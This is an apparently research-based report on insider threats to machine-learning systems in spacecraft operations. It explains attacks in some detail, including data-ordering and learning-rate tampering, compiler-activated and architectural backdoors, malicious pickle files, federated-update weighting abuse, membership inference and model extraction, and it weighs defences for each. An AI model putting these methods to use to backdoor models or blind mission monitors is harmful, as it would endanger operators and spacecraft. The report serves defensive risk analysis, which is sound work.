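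The steps that follow a model's calculation can matter as much as the model. ESA's benchmark includes two versions of a detector called Telemanom, one of which prunes weaker detections. On a small set of channels from one mission, the version without pruning found 89% of events, but most of its alarms were false. Pruning removed nearly all the false alarms but reduced the share of events found to 42%. The overall score still rose from 0.18 to 0.79 because the benchmark gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, which is reasonable when controllers are busy. An insider could therefore make a detector miss about half of the events it used to find and present the change as an improvement.

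Test sets are easy to influence when faults are rare. The test data for the benchmark's second mission contains nine true anomalies, so relabelling or removing one changes the share a model finds by up to 11 percentage points. Even good monitors miss many events, so one more miss would be hard to notice. Alcarria and colleagues' monitor found 41% of events on one mission and 62% on the other.

A bad training setting can ruin a model. Thummala and colleagues showed this in a simulation with NASA flight software, using sensor data from a suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. Their malware changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction during training, and then retrained a model that predicts changes in velocity. The model's average squared error was close to zero at a learning rate of 0.001, but between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ at rates from 0.62 to 0.90. The simulated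 attacker was an outsider who had broken into the ground systems, but a model developer could make the same change by editing one line. Any test would expose such a model, so an insider who wanted it to enter service would also have to control the test.

### Changing the order of training examples

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) damaged models by changing the order of the training data, without altering the data itself, the labels or the settings. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which the software takes a small batch of examples, corrects the weights slightly, and moves on to the next batch. The method assumes that the batches are random, but few people check that they are.

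To see why order matters, let θ₁ be the weights at the start and η the learning rate. Let gⱼ be the slope of the error for batch j at the starting weights, and Hⱼ the rate at which that slope changes. After N batches, the weights are approximately

θ₁ − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ, where the last sum covers every pair in which batch k came before batch j.

The second sum, unlike the first, depends on the order, so an attacker can choose an order in which it pulls the weights away from a good solution. Shumailov and colleagues did this by training a small model of their own on the same batches and sorting the examples by how badly it predicted them.

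On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained normally reached 90.5% accuracy. Rearranging whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. When individual examples were sorted into new batches, the models peaked at between 26% and 31%, before the attack had properly started, and their accuracy then fell close to chance. On a set of news articles, rearranging whole batches changed accuracy by less than one point, so the effect depends on the task.

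The attacker needs access to the software that draws the samples, or to the storage or operating system that delivers them. A system administrator could have that access without permission to edit the archive or the model. Several versions of the attack use every example exactly once, so an inventory of the training data would look correct.

None of these experiments used telemetry. The attack works only on models that learn batch by batch, such as N-HiTS, not on monitors that calculate their reference values from the whole dataset at once. A model with the largest losses would fail an acceptance test, so the attack seems most useful for delaying an update or making it slightly worse. A log of the order in which the software used the examples would give an auditor a record to check.

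### Withholding an update or going back without cause

The least technical way to tamper with retraining is to leave an old model in use. Someone who controls the schedule or signs off new models can do this without changing any file, and the model gets worse as the spacecraft changes.

Delays are normal because updates come in batches and need testing. An insider can always ask for one more test, or even object that the new data might be poisoned. Some missions may retrain only when a drift detector reports a change, a policy that *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* calls informed retraining. On those missions, making the detector less sensitive would prevent updates without anyone refusing them.

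Rolling back to an earlier model has the same effect. Shigol and colleagues sensibly recommend that updates be reversible, but anyone who can reverse an update can also reverse a good one. The record of a rollback should therefore include the reason and the test results that support it.

### Telling tampering from natural drift

Suppose the readings around 26 in the invented example were harmless because controllers had begun switching on a heater near the sensor for 5% of each orbit. The retraining data would contain the same numbers, but "normal" would be the correct label. The median-based alarm, which resisted the insider, would sound every time the heater came on. No calculation on this sensor's readings alone can distinguish tampering from the heater's effect.

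Evidence of tampering has to come from outside the altered data. The command log would show whether anyone had switched on a heater. Related channels can also expose a false change, because an insider who rewrote one channel may have forgotten the others. A heater also draws current, and an ageing battery should change in voltage, temperature and charging time together. New telemetry is another check, because a change made only in the archive does not appear in the next day's readings, while real drift continues after retraining.

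These checks work best against altered readings. If the readings are genuine and only the label is false, the readings will be physically consistent and the fault will continue in live telemetry. An investigator would then compare the label with the anomaly report and the command log, and find out who assigned it and when. If a label was changed months after the event and shortly before a retraining run, there is reason to ask why, though the change could be an honest correction.

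Researchers have had little chance to test such comparisons on public data. ESA removed channel names and measurement types from its benchmark to protect the missions, so outside researchers cannot use knowledge of batteries or heaters to judge a suspicious change. There are also no confirmed attacks to learn from. Peled and colleagues collected more than 200 satellite incidents and still class attacks on learned models as an emerging threat. For now, the judgement depends on engineers who know the spacecraft, and they may include the insider.

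### Learning on board

Several spacecraft had trained models in orbit by late 2026, including OPS-SAT, D-Orbit's ION SCV004 and the small satellite that tracked the Moon. Some of OPS-SAT's models were for fault detection. *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2023) describes how ION SCV004 learned from a small number of examples. Lupu and colleagues ran three training sessions, in August and December 2025, and report that the company Starcloud also trained a small language model in orbit that year.

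When a model is trained on board, people on the ground still control the starting weights, the settings and often the labels. Lupu and colleagues used only 40 images, about 30 for training, 2 for validation and 8 for testing, so a single wrong training label would affect more than 3% of the training set. The test labels also came from the ground, so someone who had marked the Moon slightly off-centre in every image could have produced a model that scored well but pointed the spacecraft slightly wrong. The spacecraft's file system checks for corrupted files, but it would have accepted false labels that arrived by the normal route.

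In that experiment, the team could inspect the images because it had to download them for labelling. A satellite that learns from its own unlabelled data may never send that data down. *Intelligent Spectrum Management in Satellite Communications* (2025) describes an arrangement in which engineers train a model on the ground and the satellite fine-tunes it on local data. The operator then knows what the model was like at launch but may not be able to reconstruct what changed it. Thummala and colleagues add that someone with command access could use up the spacecraft's computing time and power by ordering far too many rounds of training, a threat that matters little on the ground.

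### Federated learning

In federated learning, several satellites or sites train one model together without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the new weights. *FedOrbit* (2026) sets out the usual procedure for a constellation. Satellites in the same orbit first combine their models:

orbit model = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights from satellite k, nₖ for its number of training examples, and n for the total in that orbit. A ground station then averages the orbit models in the same way, using only the orbits it can reach in that round.

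This gives an insider new ways to interfere. In another invented example, ten satellites have 1,000 examples each, so each should contribute 10% of the orbit model. If an engineer makes one satellite report 9,000 examples, its share rises to 50%, unless someone checks the count. The person who plans antenna contacts also influences the result, because an orbit that misses its contact is left out of that round. Ground operators receive only one average per orbit, so they may be unable to tell which satellite sent a strange update.

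Replacing the average with something like a median would limit the influence of one satellite. But satellites over the poles and the tropics collect different data, so an uncompromised one can look like an outlier. Wang (2026), in *On-Orbit Space AI*, adds that radiation can corrupt calculations without causing a crash, so a strange update may also come from a hardware fault. Secure aggregation, which protects participants' privacy by revealing only the combined update, makes the cause even harder to find.

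The problem grows when the satellites belong to different companies. Elmahallawy and Jodeiri Akbarfam (2025), in *Decentralized Trust for Space AI*, warn of biased or falsified updates in such partnerships and propose a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The ledger can preserve evidence of who submitted an update, but it cannot establish whether the data behind the update was trustworthy, and the other companies may have no right to inspect that data.

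Federated learning across satellites does not appear to have flown by late 2026. Wang's April 2026 survey mentions flight demonstrations only on single spacecraft, and none of the missions that Lupu and colleagues listed that October trained a shared model. Federated training between ground sites needs no launch, so operators may meet these problems there first.

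## What can suppliers change before the operator takes over?

Operators usually build machine-learning pipelines from public data, pretrained models, free software libraries and bought hardware. A supplier's employee could alter any of these before the operator's own access rules apply.

One recent project shows how many organisations can be involved. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Prithvi, a large image model from IBM and NASA, on a computer aboard the International Space Station. They shrank the model from 1.2 gigabytes to 73 megabytes by training a smaller one to imitate its outputs. They added small task-specific parts called heads and trained them on published datasets of clouds, floods and landslides. They also prepared the model for the Kanyini satellite, whose camera contains an Intel Myriad-2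 chip for running neural networks.

The table lists what a mission might receive in this way.

| Supplied item | What a supplier's employee could alter | What the operator can inspect on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets and labels | Readings, pictures, labels, or the choice of examples | Samples of the labels, value ranges, and the original archive if it is public |
| Pretrained model | Weights, or extra branches in the network | File format, list of layers, results on the operator's own data |
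| Training library | Code that runs during training, saving or loading | Source code if it is open, version numbers, the publisher's checksums |
| Compiler for an onboard chip | The instructions that the chip runs | Results before and after conversion, on the same inputs |
| Processor or board | Chip design, firmware, debug connections | Seals, part markings, firmware version, behaviour under test |
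| Whole model from a subcontractor | Any of the above, and the test report | The finished file and its behaviour; data and code only if the contract requires them |

### Data and pretrained models

An operator can find altered images fairly easily when the originals are public. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (Foulon, Ramos Medina and colleagues, 2026) describes a wildfire detector from a team led by Thales Alenia Space. Its training data came from 90 scenes taken by Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. An operator who received this dataset from a supplier could download the same scenes and compare the pixels. The fire labels follow a published method based on the strong infrared signal of active fires, so the operator could also regenerate a sample of them. If an expert had drawn the labels by hand, someone would have to label a sample again to check them.

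A pretrained model is harder to judge because it may perform badly on a new camera for innocent reasons. Du and colleagues trained their model on Sentinel-2 images, whose pixels are 10 to 20 metres across, while Kanyini's are 75 metres across. The model initially classified fewer than 40% of Kanyini image tiles correctly as cloudy or clear, but 97% after the team retrained its head on Kanyini's own images. A poor first result is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and a dishonest supplier could blame the camera for errors that sabotage caused.

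In these tests, Du and colleagues froze the main network and retrained only the head. This saves labelling work and uplink time, but it leaves any hidden change in the main network in place. Whether a backdoor there still worked would depend on the new head.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can harm a computer as soon as someone loads them. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, is the main example. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the loading software carries them out. These instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs system commands. An engineer who loads a malicious file may therefore give its author control of a workstation or of the server that holds the telemetry archive.

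*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contained pickle files. Researchers have found malicious pickle files there that stole login details or gave an outsider remote control of the computer. Attackers can also compromise software libraries, as they did in 2024, when users of a published AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

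SafeTensors is a safer format than pickle because it stores only the weights, so loading a file requires very few operations. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that lets pickle files call only a short list of approved functions. However, 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined contained a model that this loader would reject. Some libraries turn off this restriction so that their models will load, which leaves users dependent on scanners that look for known dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious files that the scanners missed.

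The tool PickleBall analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions the model should need. In its developers' test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Since its rules come from the library's code, tampering with the library could presumably make them too loose.

An operator can ask suppliers for SafeTensors files or convert a pickle file on an isolated computer. Neither step removes a backdoor from the weights, because the SafeTensors file contains the same numbers and the model makes the same predictions.

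### Why source code is easier to check

A reviewer can read source code and see which condition leads to which action. The wildfire detector has only about 150,000 weights, very few for a neural network, but nobody could read them and work out how the model would treat a particular pattern of pixels, because its behaviour depends on many weights at once.

The operator therefore has to rely on tests, which cover very few of the possible inputs. Each input to the wildfire detector is a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in three colour bands, or about 3.1 million numbers, each of which can take 65,536 values. The test set contains 1,174 such squares, which is enough to estimate ordinary accuracy but not to find a backdoor's trigger.

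The operator can also check source code by rebuilding the product. If it compiles the supplier's code with the same tools and settings, the result can match the delivered program exactly. Training is harder to reproduce, because it involves random choices and because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights even without tampering, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. The operator could instead deploy a copy it has retrained itself, which would remove any edit to the supplier's weights but not the effect of poisoned data.

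The supplier may also provide the test for its model. *Compromise Supply Chain*, MITRE's copy of a SPARTA entry, includes test vectors (prepared inputs for checking a system) among the things an attacker might alter before flight. A subcontractor that delivers a model, its test data and its test report controls all the evidence of the model's quality. Operators can rely less on the supplier by keeping some of their own data secret for the acceptance test.

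### Libraries, compilers and chips

Few missions write their own training software. Even ESA's Trojan Horse Hunt used an N-HiTS implementation from Darts, an open-source forecasting library, as Kotowski and colleagues report. In its entry on such dependencies, SPARTA's *Compromise Supply Chain* (2022) covers altered packages, compilers and build servers. One of its countermeasures is a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a delivered system. The list helps an operator find components with publicly known flaws, but it would not reveal a recent, unreported change by a supplier's employee.

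A model for an onboard chip usually needs conversion. Foulon and colleagues trained their detector with ordinary decimal numbers, then used software from the chipmaker AMD to convert it to 8-bit integers and compile it for an AMD Versal board. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which counts both missed fires and false alarms:

| Version of the wildfire detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Original, on a server | 95.10% |
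| 8-bit, on a server | 94.68% |
| 8-bit, on the board | 94.65% |

An operator can repeat this comparison between the original model and its 8-bit version, and it catches crude damage. When Du and colleagues scaled the input pictures differently, the original model still scored 92.08%, but the 8-bit version scored only 0.21%. The comparison does not require the flight hardware, because they got indistinguishable results from a hardware emulator and an engineering copy of Kanyini's camera.

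The comparison would not catch a backdoor that appears only after compilation. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models on which the trigger had no effect until an official, unmodified compiler had processed them. Afterwards, the trigger worked every time, while predictions on ordinary inputs stayed the same. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the models before compilation. The attacker needs to supply only the model, because the compiler's normal rounding differences activate the backdoor. The paper did not test AMD's 8-bit tool, but it cites earlier attacks in which converting a model to lower-precision numbers activated the backdoor. Operators should therefore run security tests on the compiled version as well as the original.

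A dishonest compiler supplier can tamper with the network more directly, by having the compiler add a hidden branch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes one such attack, ImpNet. The branch does not depend on the trained weights, and a review of the original model does not show it. The survey also reports models on public sharing sites with hidden branches added during export to another format. Comparing the final network's structure with the published design might expose an extra branch, if the compiled file still contains enough information.

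Suppliers can also change the hardware that the software runs on. The hardware entry in SPARTA's *Compromise Supply Chain* (2022) covers altered chip designs, active debug connections, counterfeit parts and components designed to fail later. A board with such a change can pass an acceptance test. SPARTA recommends accredited factories for custom chips but warns that a trustworthy factory does not guarantee the design that someone later loads onto a programmable chip. This matters for onboard machine learning because chips like AMD's Versal contain programmable logic.

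SPARTA's notional risk score for the most critical missions is 24 for the hardware supply chain and 22 for software dependencies, compared with 14 for poisoned training data. On this ranking, a mission should protect its hardware and software dependencies as well as the model.

### SpyChain

*SpyChain* (Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues, 2025) simulates malicious off-the-shelf components on a small satellite. It covers hardware components and the software supplied with them, not learned models, but it shows how much access a supplier can gain through one ordinary part.

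The team used NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites. NOS3 runs NASA's open-source flight software, cFS, along with simulated hardware and a ground station. The attacker was an employee of a component supplier who had access before launch. In two of the five scenarios, one malicious component acted alone, and in the other three, two components worked together.

In every scenario, the components sent spacecraft telemetry to an unauthorised ground station. They could also crash their own software in a way that looked like an ordinary bug, disrupt the flight software, or send false messages to controllers. One such message reported a pressure drop in the thrusters and recommended switching them off. SPARTA's maintainers have since added cooperation between malicious components to the catalogue as a separate technique.

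These effects were possible because cFS components exchange messages over a shared software bus that does not check which components may read or send which messages. A component can therefore read telemetry it does not need and publish data under a misleading name. If false readings reached the archive, they could end up in the training data for a telemetry monitor, although Vanlyssel and colleagues did not test this.

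They proposed several defences:

- Monitor how often each component sends messages, uses the radio or calls operating-system functions.
- Give each component a list of messages it may read or send, and block the rest.
- Limit the operating-system functions that each component can call.
- Require suppliers to document the origin of their parts and make their software builds repeatable.
- Teach controllers what normal message traffic looks like.

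The evidence for these defences is thin. The team's prototype message limiter ran inside the malicious component, and the prototype access list ran inside a single application. A hostile supplier would leave such checks out, so the checks need to be part of the shared flight software. The team also could not fully integrate the limits on operating-system functions into the simulator.

The attack results have limits too. NOS3 sends all radio traffic to one ground station, which the researchers assumed belonged to the attacker. A real attacker would need an antenna in the right place at the right time. The simulator also leaves out radiation, heat and changes in link quality.

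Vanlyssel and colleagues consider a supplier's employee a more realistic attacker than someone who edits the core flight software, because NASA reviews changes to cFS in public and mission teams check each other's work. This argument is persuasive for the public version of cFS, but less so for a small mission where one or two engineers assemble the final software.

### Assembly, test and launch

The parts of a spacecraft and the people who supplied them come together during assembly, test and launch operations. SPARTA's *Assembly, Test, and Launch Operation Compromise* (2022), technique IA-0012, treats this period as a separate route for attack. Components exchange real data for the first time. Engineers connect laptops, simulators, test controllers and data recorders to the same command paths that the spacecraft will use in orbit. Suppliers' support accounts can move software from a test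 server to the flight hardware.

An earlier version of SPARTA's entry *Assembly, Test, and Launch Operation Compromise* adds that physical security may be weaker at this stage than during development. Teams are also under pressure to finish. They load late firmware, set encryption keys and freeze the configuration, so a supplier's engineer may have a good reason to install a new model file days before shipping.

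Files from the period before the operator takes over can become the master copies for the whole mission. A provenance record therefore has to start before that period to reveal changes made during it.

SPARTA's countermeasures begin with a list of every person, device and account that can affect the development environment. Teams should inspect hardware whenever it changes hands and use packaging that shows whether it has been opened. They should also disable unneeded debug connections before operations begin, though this may be impossible unless the designers planned for it.

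### Small teams and large programmes

Large programmes can afford to check suppliers before they buy. SPARTA provides sample requirements for a supplier review before any contract, protections based on the US standard NIST SP 800-161, and extra scrutiny of mission-critical parts. Buyers must also get special approval for parts that do not come from the original manufacturer or an authorised distributor. However, a supplier review assesses the company and may reveal little about an employee who joins or develops a grievance after the contract is signed.

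Small-satellite teams usually receive compiled firmware, drivers and a description of the interface, but rarely the source code, according to Vanlyssel and colleagues. Taking the firmware apart takes more time and money than most of these teams have. Although a small team cannot realistically inspect the inside of a chip, it can still refuse pickle files, keep its own test data and compare a model before and after compilation. These steps need only ordinary computers and perhaps a development board.

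The two groups also share suppliers. BAE Systems' *Evaluating the threat of malicious insiders on space supply chains* (2025) describes how someone at a small contractor that makes one component might reach sensitive data through a larger partner's systems. The article gives no real case, and BAE Systems is itself a defence and security contractor. The article also points out that security vetting varies widely across the space supply chain, so a large programme may vet its main contractor carefully but not the small company that trained the model.

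## What mission data can leak, and by which routes?

An insider can leak mission data by copying files, or by querying a model whose answers contain traces of its training data. Copying is easier and yields far more data. Querying matters mainly when an insider can use a model but is not authorized to see its training data.

### What is worth stealing

A telemetry archive shows where a spacecraft is weak. According to SPARTA, routine health data can reveal battery and thermal margins, mode changes and safe-mode entries. Weber and Franke single out records of past incidents as data that attackers should never get.

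Command databases help an attacker imitate the operator. SPARTA's *Gather Spacecraft Communications Information* lists details useful to an attacker, including command formats, the authentication scheme, the codes that unlock critical commands and the periods when the spacecraft accepts commands. A thief could use these to write correctly formatted commands, but a spacecraft that authenticates its uplink would still reject them unless the thief also had the right keys.

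An attacker who knows the alarm thresholds can also keep a disturbance just below the level that triggers a response, according to SPARTA's *Gather Spacecraft Design Information*. Someone who stole a telemetry monitor could do the same by testing disturbances on a private copy until one raised no alert.

Labels show what an operator looks for. In ESA's telemetry benchmark, Kotowski and colleagues marked 844 events among 1.55 billion readings, recorded which channels each event affected and grouped similar events into classes. A thief with labels like these would know which events and channels to look at. Labels on satellite images can be more sensitive than the images themselves. Anyone may be able to buy a picture of a harbour, but a label naming one type of submarine shows what the operator is tracking.

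Restricted imagery can also reveal how good the camera is. Model weights are worth money to a competitor, and they may contain traces of all the data above.

### Copying the files

The files are often small. The readings in ESA's benchmark, from 176 channels on two missions, compress to 7.3 gigabytes. A forecaster like the one in Trojan Horse Hunt, with 12.7 million weights, takes up about 50 megabytes at four bytes per weight. A memory stick could hold both. A full archive with thousands of channels would be larger, but an insider who knows the spacecraft can pick out the revealing parts.

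Developers are well placed to leak mission data. SPARTA's *Compromised Developer Site* (2022) describes the telemetry captures, test data and documents at developer sites as often more complete than the flight archives. The entry's notional risk score for the most critical missions is 24, well above the score for poisoned training data. The entry also covers a slower theft, in which someone adds an export feature to the software before launch and the finished system later sends data to an outside address. Machine-learning teams add to the exposure because, as Weber and Franke point out, they need realistic mission data to test a training algorithm long before the tool enters service.

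Mission data may also be copied at a partner organisation. SPARTA technique EXF-0009, *Compromised Partner Site*, covers commercial ground stations, relay networks, operations contractors and data processors. An attacker there can duplicate telemetry and payload feeds or collect files from shared repositories. The data then leave through the partner's normal distribution channels, so the operator may see nothing unusual in its own logs. SPARTA describes an attacker who has gained a foothold in the partner's systems, but an employee of the partner would already have that foothold.

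### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. It works because models often make smaller errors on their training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could do this using only a model's outputs, and tested the attack on models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

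The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, is a common current version:

1. The attacker trains dozens of practice models, called shadow models, some with the record in question and some without it.
2. The attacker runs the record through every shadow model and notes the errors.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the errors of models that saw the record and another to the errors of models that did not.
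4. The attacker runs the record through the real model and checks which curve fits its error better.

Suppose the shadow models that saw a stretch of telemetry have an average error of 0.20 and the others 0.26, both with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the real model's error is 0.21, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

exp(−0.01² / (2 × 0.02²)) ÷ exp(−0.05² / (2 × 0.02²)) = e³ ≈ 20

The result is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training set as if it was not. The attacker must already have the record, and learns only whether the model was trained on it.

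There appear to be no published membership-inference results for spacecraft telemetry models. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest results, from attacks on N-HiTS, the design ESOC is considering. The models forecast brain recordings (EEG) and household electricity use. Each model was trained on data from 20 people or households, and the attackers had to tell these from 20 others. The table gives the best result in each case.

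| Data | What the attacker can train shadow models on | Single records found, at 0.1% false alarms | Whole individuals found, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | The candidate records | 23.3% | 100% |
| EEG | Only other people's records | 2.4% | 42% |
| Electricity | The candidate records | 6.7% | 73% |
| Electricity | Only other households' records | 0.9% | 13% |

Identifying a person was much easier than identifying a single record, because the attacker could combine evidence from thousands of records. The nearest equivalent in space would be finding out which satellites' data trained a fleet-wide model. That may be harder than the EEG result suggests, since brain signals are very distinctive and satellites of one design may behave alike. Training on more individuals weakened the attacks, while longer forecasts made single records easier to identify. The longest forecast tested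 was 80 steps, compared with 400 in ESA's competition.

*Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage from image models on two public sets of remote-sensing pictures, UC-Merced and AID. The LiRA attack scored 0.785 and 0.689 against ordinary classifiers, where 0.5 is guessing. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.7% and 7.1% of the training pictures. Models that label every pixel, as cloud and flood maps require, may leak more. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis, 2022) found them considerably more vulnerable than classifiers under some assumptions about the attacker.

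### Reconstructing data and models

Reconstruction attacks try to recover the training data itself. In the version Weber and Franke describe, the attacker submits many variations of an input and looks for one that gets a perfect confidence score, which suggests a match with a training record. An attacker who already knows part of the record has less to guess. A perfect score does not prove a match, because models can also give very high confidence scores to inputs that were not in the training data.

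Trojan Horse Hunt offers indirect evidence that patterns can be recovered from telemetry models. The contestants never saw the poisoned data, yet the best teams closely approximated many of the triggers by using the models. However, Kotowski and colleagues had given them the clean model and the length of the triggers, and had told them that the forecasts copied the triggers. Each trigger also appeared dozens of times in the fine-tuning data. A fault that appeared only once in the data would probably be much harder to recover.

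Model extraction copies the model itself through queries. It is easiest with logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns inputs x₁ to xₙ into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Each query gives one equation in the unknowns b and w₁ to wₙ, so n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. A classifier that uses 16 telemetry channels would need 17 queries. Nobody could solve for the millions of weights in an N-HiTS model this way, but an insider could train another model to imitate its outputs. Du and colleagues used the same idea legitimately to shrink their image model for use in orbit.

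### Assistants that repeat confidential text

A language model learns by predicting the next word. If a confidential recovery procedure appears in dozens of weekly reports, fine-tuning on those reports trains the model to predict the procedure each time it appears. The model may eventually complete the passage word for word when a user types its opening sentence. Repetition makes this more likely, according to Jarmul's *privacy attacks on deep learning systems*. It is unknown how often this happens with spacecraft documents.

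An assistant can also leak text it was never trained on. Many assistants search a document store and write their answers from what they find. If the assistant's account can open every anomaly report, a contractor may get passages from reports that the contractor isn't allowed to open. Running each search with the user's permissions fixes this.

Monitoring records are a less obvious source of leaks. Some language models send each piece of text to a few of their many specialised sub-networks. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) examines how much the records of those choices reveal about the training data beyond what the model's answers already disclose. A system administrator might see such records without being authorised to read the training documents.

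### When querying a model is worth the trouble

An insider who can copy the archive has no reason to train 64 shadow models, as Johansson and colleagues did, to learn whether it contains a particular record. The low risk scores that Shigol and colleagues give to privacy attacks therefore seem right for such an insider.

Weber and Franke think staff who are allowed to use a model but not to open its data are the most likely to attempt extraction. An analyst at a partner company, for example, might have an account on an image classifier and a folder of commercial satellite pictures. The analyst could test which of those pictures the model was trained on and so learn which sites interest the operator. This would probably require the exact pictures from the training set, because the published tests assume that the attacker has the real records.

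Handing over the model file carries more risk. In 2023 the French defence procurement agency, DGA, set a public challenge on an "export model", an image classifier trained on aircraft photographs. Its developers had made it forget sensitive classes and then fine-tuned it without them. Héliou, Thouvenot and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI Friendly Hacker* how their team from the defence company Thales won both tasks.

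One task was to distinguish 800 training photographs from 800 others. A simple rule, which assumed the model had trained on every photograph it classified correctly, was right 56% of the time. The team's best combination of attacks reached 65%, which is still weak when guessing gives 50%.

The other task was to work out which of the missing aircraft classes the original model had learned, and the team got every answer right. They continued training the export model on the missing classes and compared its progress with that of control models that had never seen them. They expected the model to relearn a forgotten class faster than it would learn a new one.

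This method requires the weights, because someone who can only send queries cannot continue the training. It also requires pictures of each suspected class. A foreign customer with the weights of a satellite ship detector could therefore test whether it once recognised a particular warship, but could not use the method to list every class it no longer recognises.

### ESA's leakage hackathon

Space War reported that ESA's project on AI security planned a challenge called "Data Heist" for 2025 and a hackathon day to close the series. The hackathon that PINEBERRY announced, "Detect Leaking Data", had a half-hour introduction, mainly about leaks in text, and three hours for participants to look for leaks in supplied data. The organisers did not say in advance which part of the system would be the target. They offered recognition for accurate detection, originality and clear explanation.

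No results appear to have been published, so the event provides no figures on how well people can detect such leaks. Three hours would have left little time to train shadow models anyway.

### Defences against leakage and what they cost

The main defence during development is to use less sensitive data, for example from another mission, as Weber and Franke recommend. But the best method for one mission may not be the best for another. In ESA's benchmark, a version of the Telemanom detector did best on one mission, while much simpler methods did best on the other. Removing names and dates is less disruptive. Kotowski and colleagues confirmed that their algorithms gave the same results before and after they anonymised the benchmark. Data-loss prevention software can also look for sensitive files leaving a network, but it may miss theft by a developer whose job involves moving gigabytes of telemetry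 every week.

For models in use, Weber and Franke suggest hiding confidence scores and limiting how many queries each user can make. Without the scores, some extraction attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. Neither measure makes the model less accurate, but hiding the scores removes one way for controllers to tell a firm alert from a doubtful one. The measures do little to protect a forecasting model. Johansson and colleagues' attacks used only the forecasts, which the operator cannot hide from the people who need them. Testing one record took a single query to the real model.

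Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. For any group S of possible models, and leaving aside a small allowance for failure,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. The usual method caps the correction that each training example can make to the weights, then adds random noise. Johansson and colleagues tried this on N-HiTS with the electricity data:

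| Training method | Single records found, at 0.1% false alarms | Increase in average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | – |
| Cap only | 5.7% | 4% |
| Cap and noise of 0.2 | 5.7% | 6% |
| Cap and noise of 0.8 | 4.9% | 11% |
| Cap and noise of 1.0 | 3.3% | 19% |

Halving the attack's success made forecasts about a fifth worse, a large loss for a tool meant to detect small deviations. The test also covered only single records. One safe-mode event would appear in many overlapping training windows, so protecting each window separately might not hide it.

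An operator can instead train a separate model for each clearance level. It then has to train the model for uncleared users from scratch, or from a base model trained without restricted data, because the French challenge showed that traces of such data can survive in an edited copy of a model. It also has to calculate that model's alarm thresholds and scaling values without restricted data, since these values can carry information about the data used to calculate them.

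This gives the strongest protection, since a model cannot leak data that had no part in making it. The cost is less training data for the uncleared model, and another model to test and retrain. Nobody seems to have measured the loss of accuracy for clearance levels, but Duong and colleagues compared shared and separate training across 10 sites for UC-Merced and 20 for AID:

| Training arrangement | UC-Merced accuracy | UC-Merced attack score | AID accuracy | AID attack score |
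|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 97.1% | 0.785 | 93.4% | 0.689 |
| Sites share weights | 87.3% | 0.695 | 84.4% | 0.600 |
| Sites share weights and image features | 92.5% | 0.626 | 87.2% | 0.597 |
| Each site trains alone | 79.1% | 0.565 | 71.2% | 0.542 |

Sites that trained alone lost 18 and 22 percentage points of accuracy. Each had only a tenth or a twentieth of the pictures, so a mission that withholds a small restricted set should lose much less. The loss could still be large for objects that appear mostly in restricted pictures, which may be the ones uncleared users most need to recognise.

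## Has this happened, and how likely is it?

The studies that warn most strongly about insiders and satellite models cite no confirmed case. Shigol and colleagues base their risk assessment on published model designs, not on incidents. Peled and colleagues still regard attacks on learned models as an emerging threat. Hugh Taylor and Marc Feldman, who wrote a book on space piracy, predict in a Via Satellite column that satellite hacking will surge, partly because of insiders, but they name no insider attack on a satellite.

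The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such an attack has never happened. A backdoor that nobody has activated causes no incident, tampering with retraining can look like drift, and an operator that discovers either may prefer to deal with it privately.

Even well-known attacks can be hard to reconstruct. In 2008, someone interfered with NASA's Terra satellite for more than two minutes in June and more than nine minutes in October. According to *Towards Principled Risk Scores for Space Cyber Risk Management* (Ear, Bailey and Xu, 2024), investigators concluded that the attacker had gained control of the satellite but gone no further. One report traced the entry point to a commercial ground station in Svalbard, whose operator found no sign of a break-in.

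### Insiders in space programmes

The closest confirmed cases in the space sector involve secrecy and money, not sabotage. *NASA's Insider Threat Program* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2022) describes three such cases, all concerning undisclosed ties to China.

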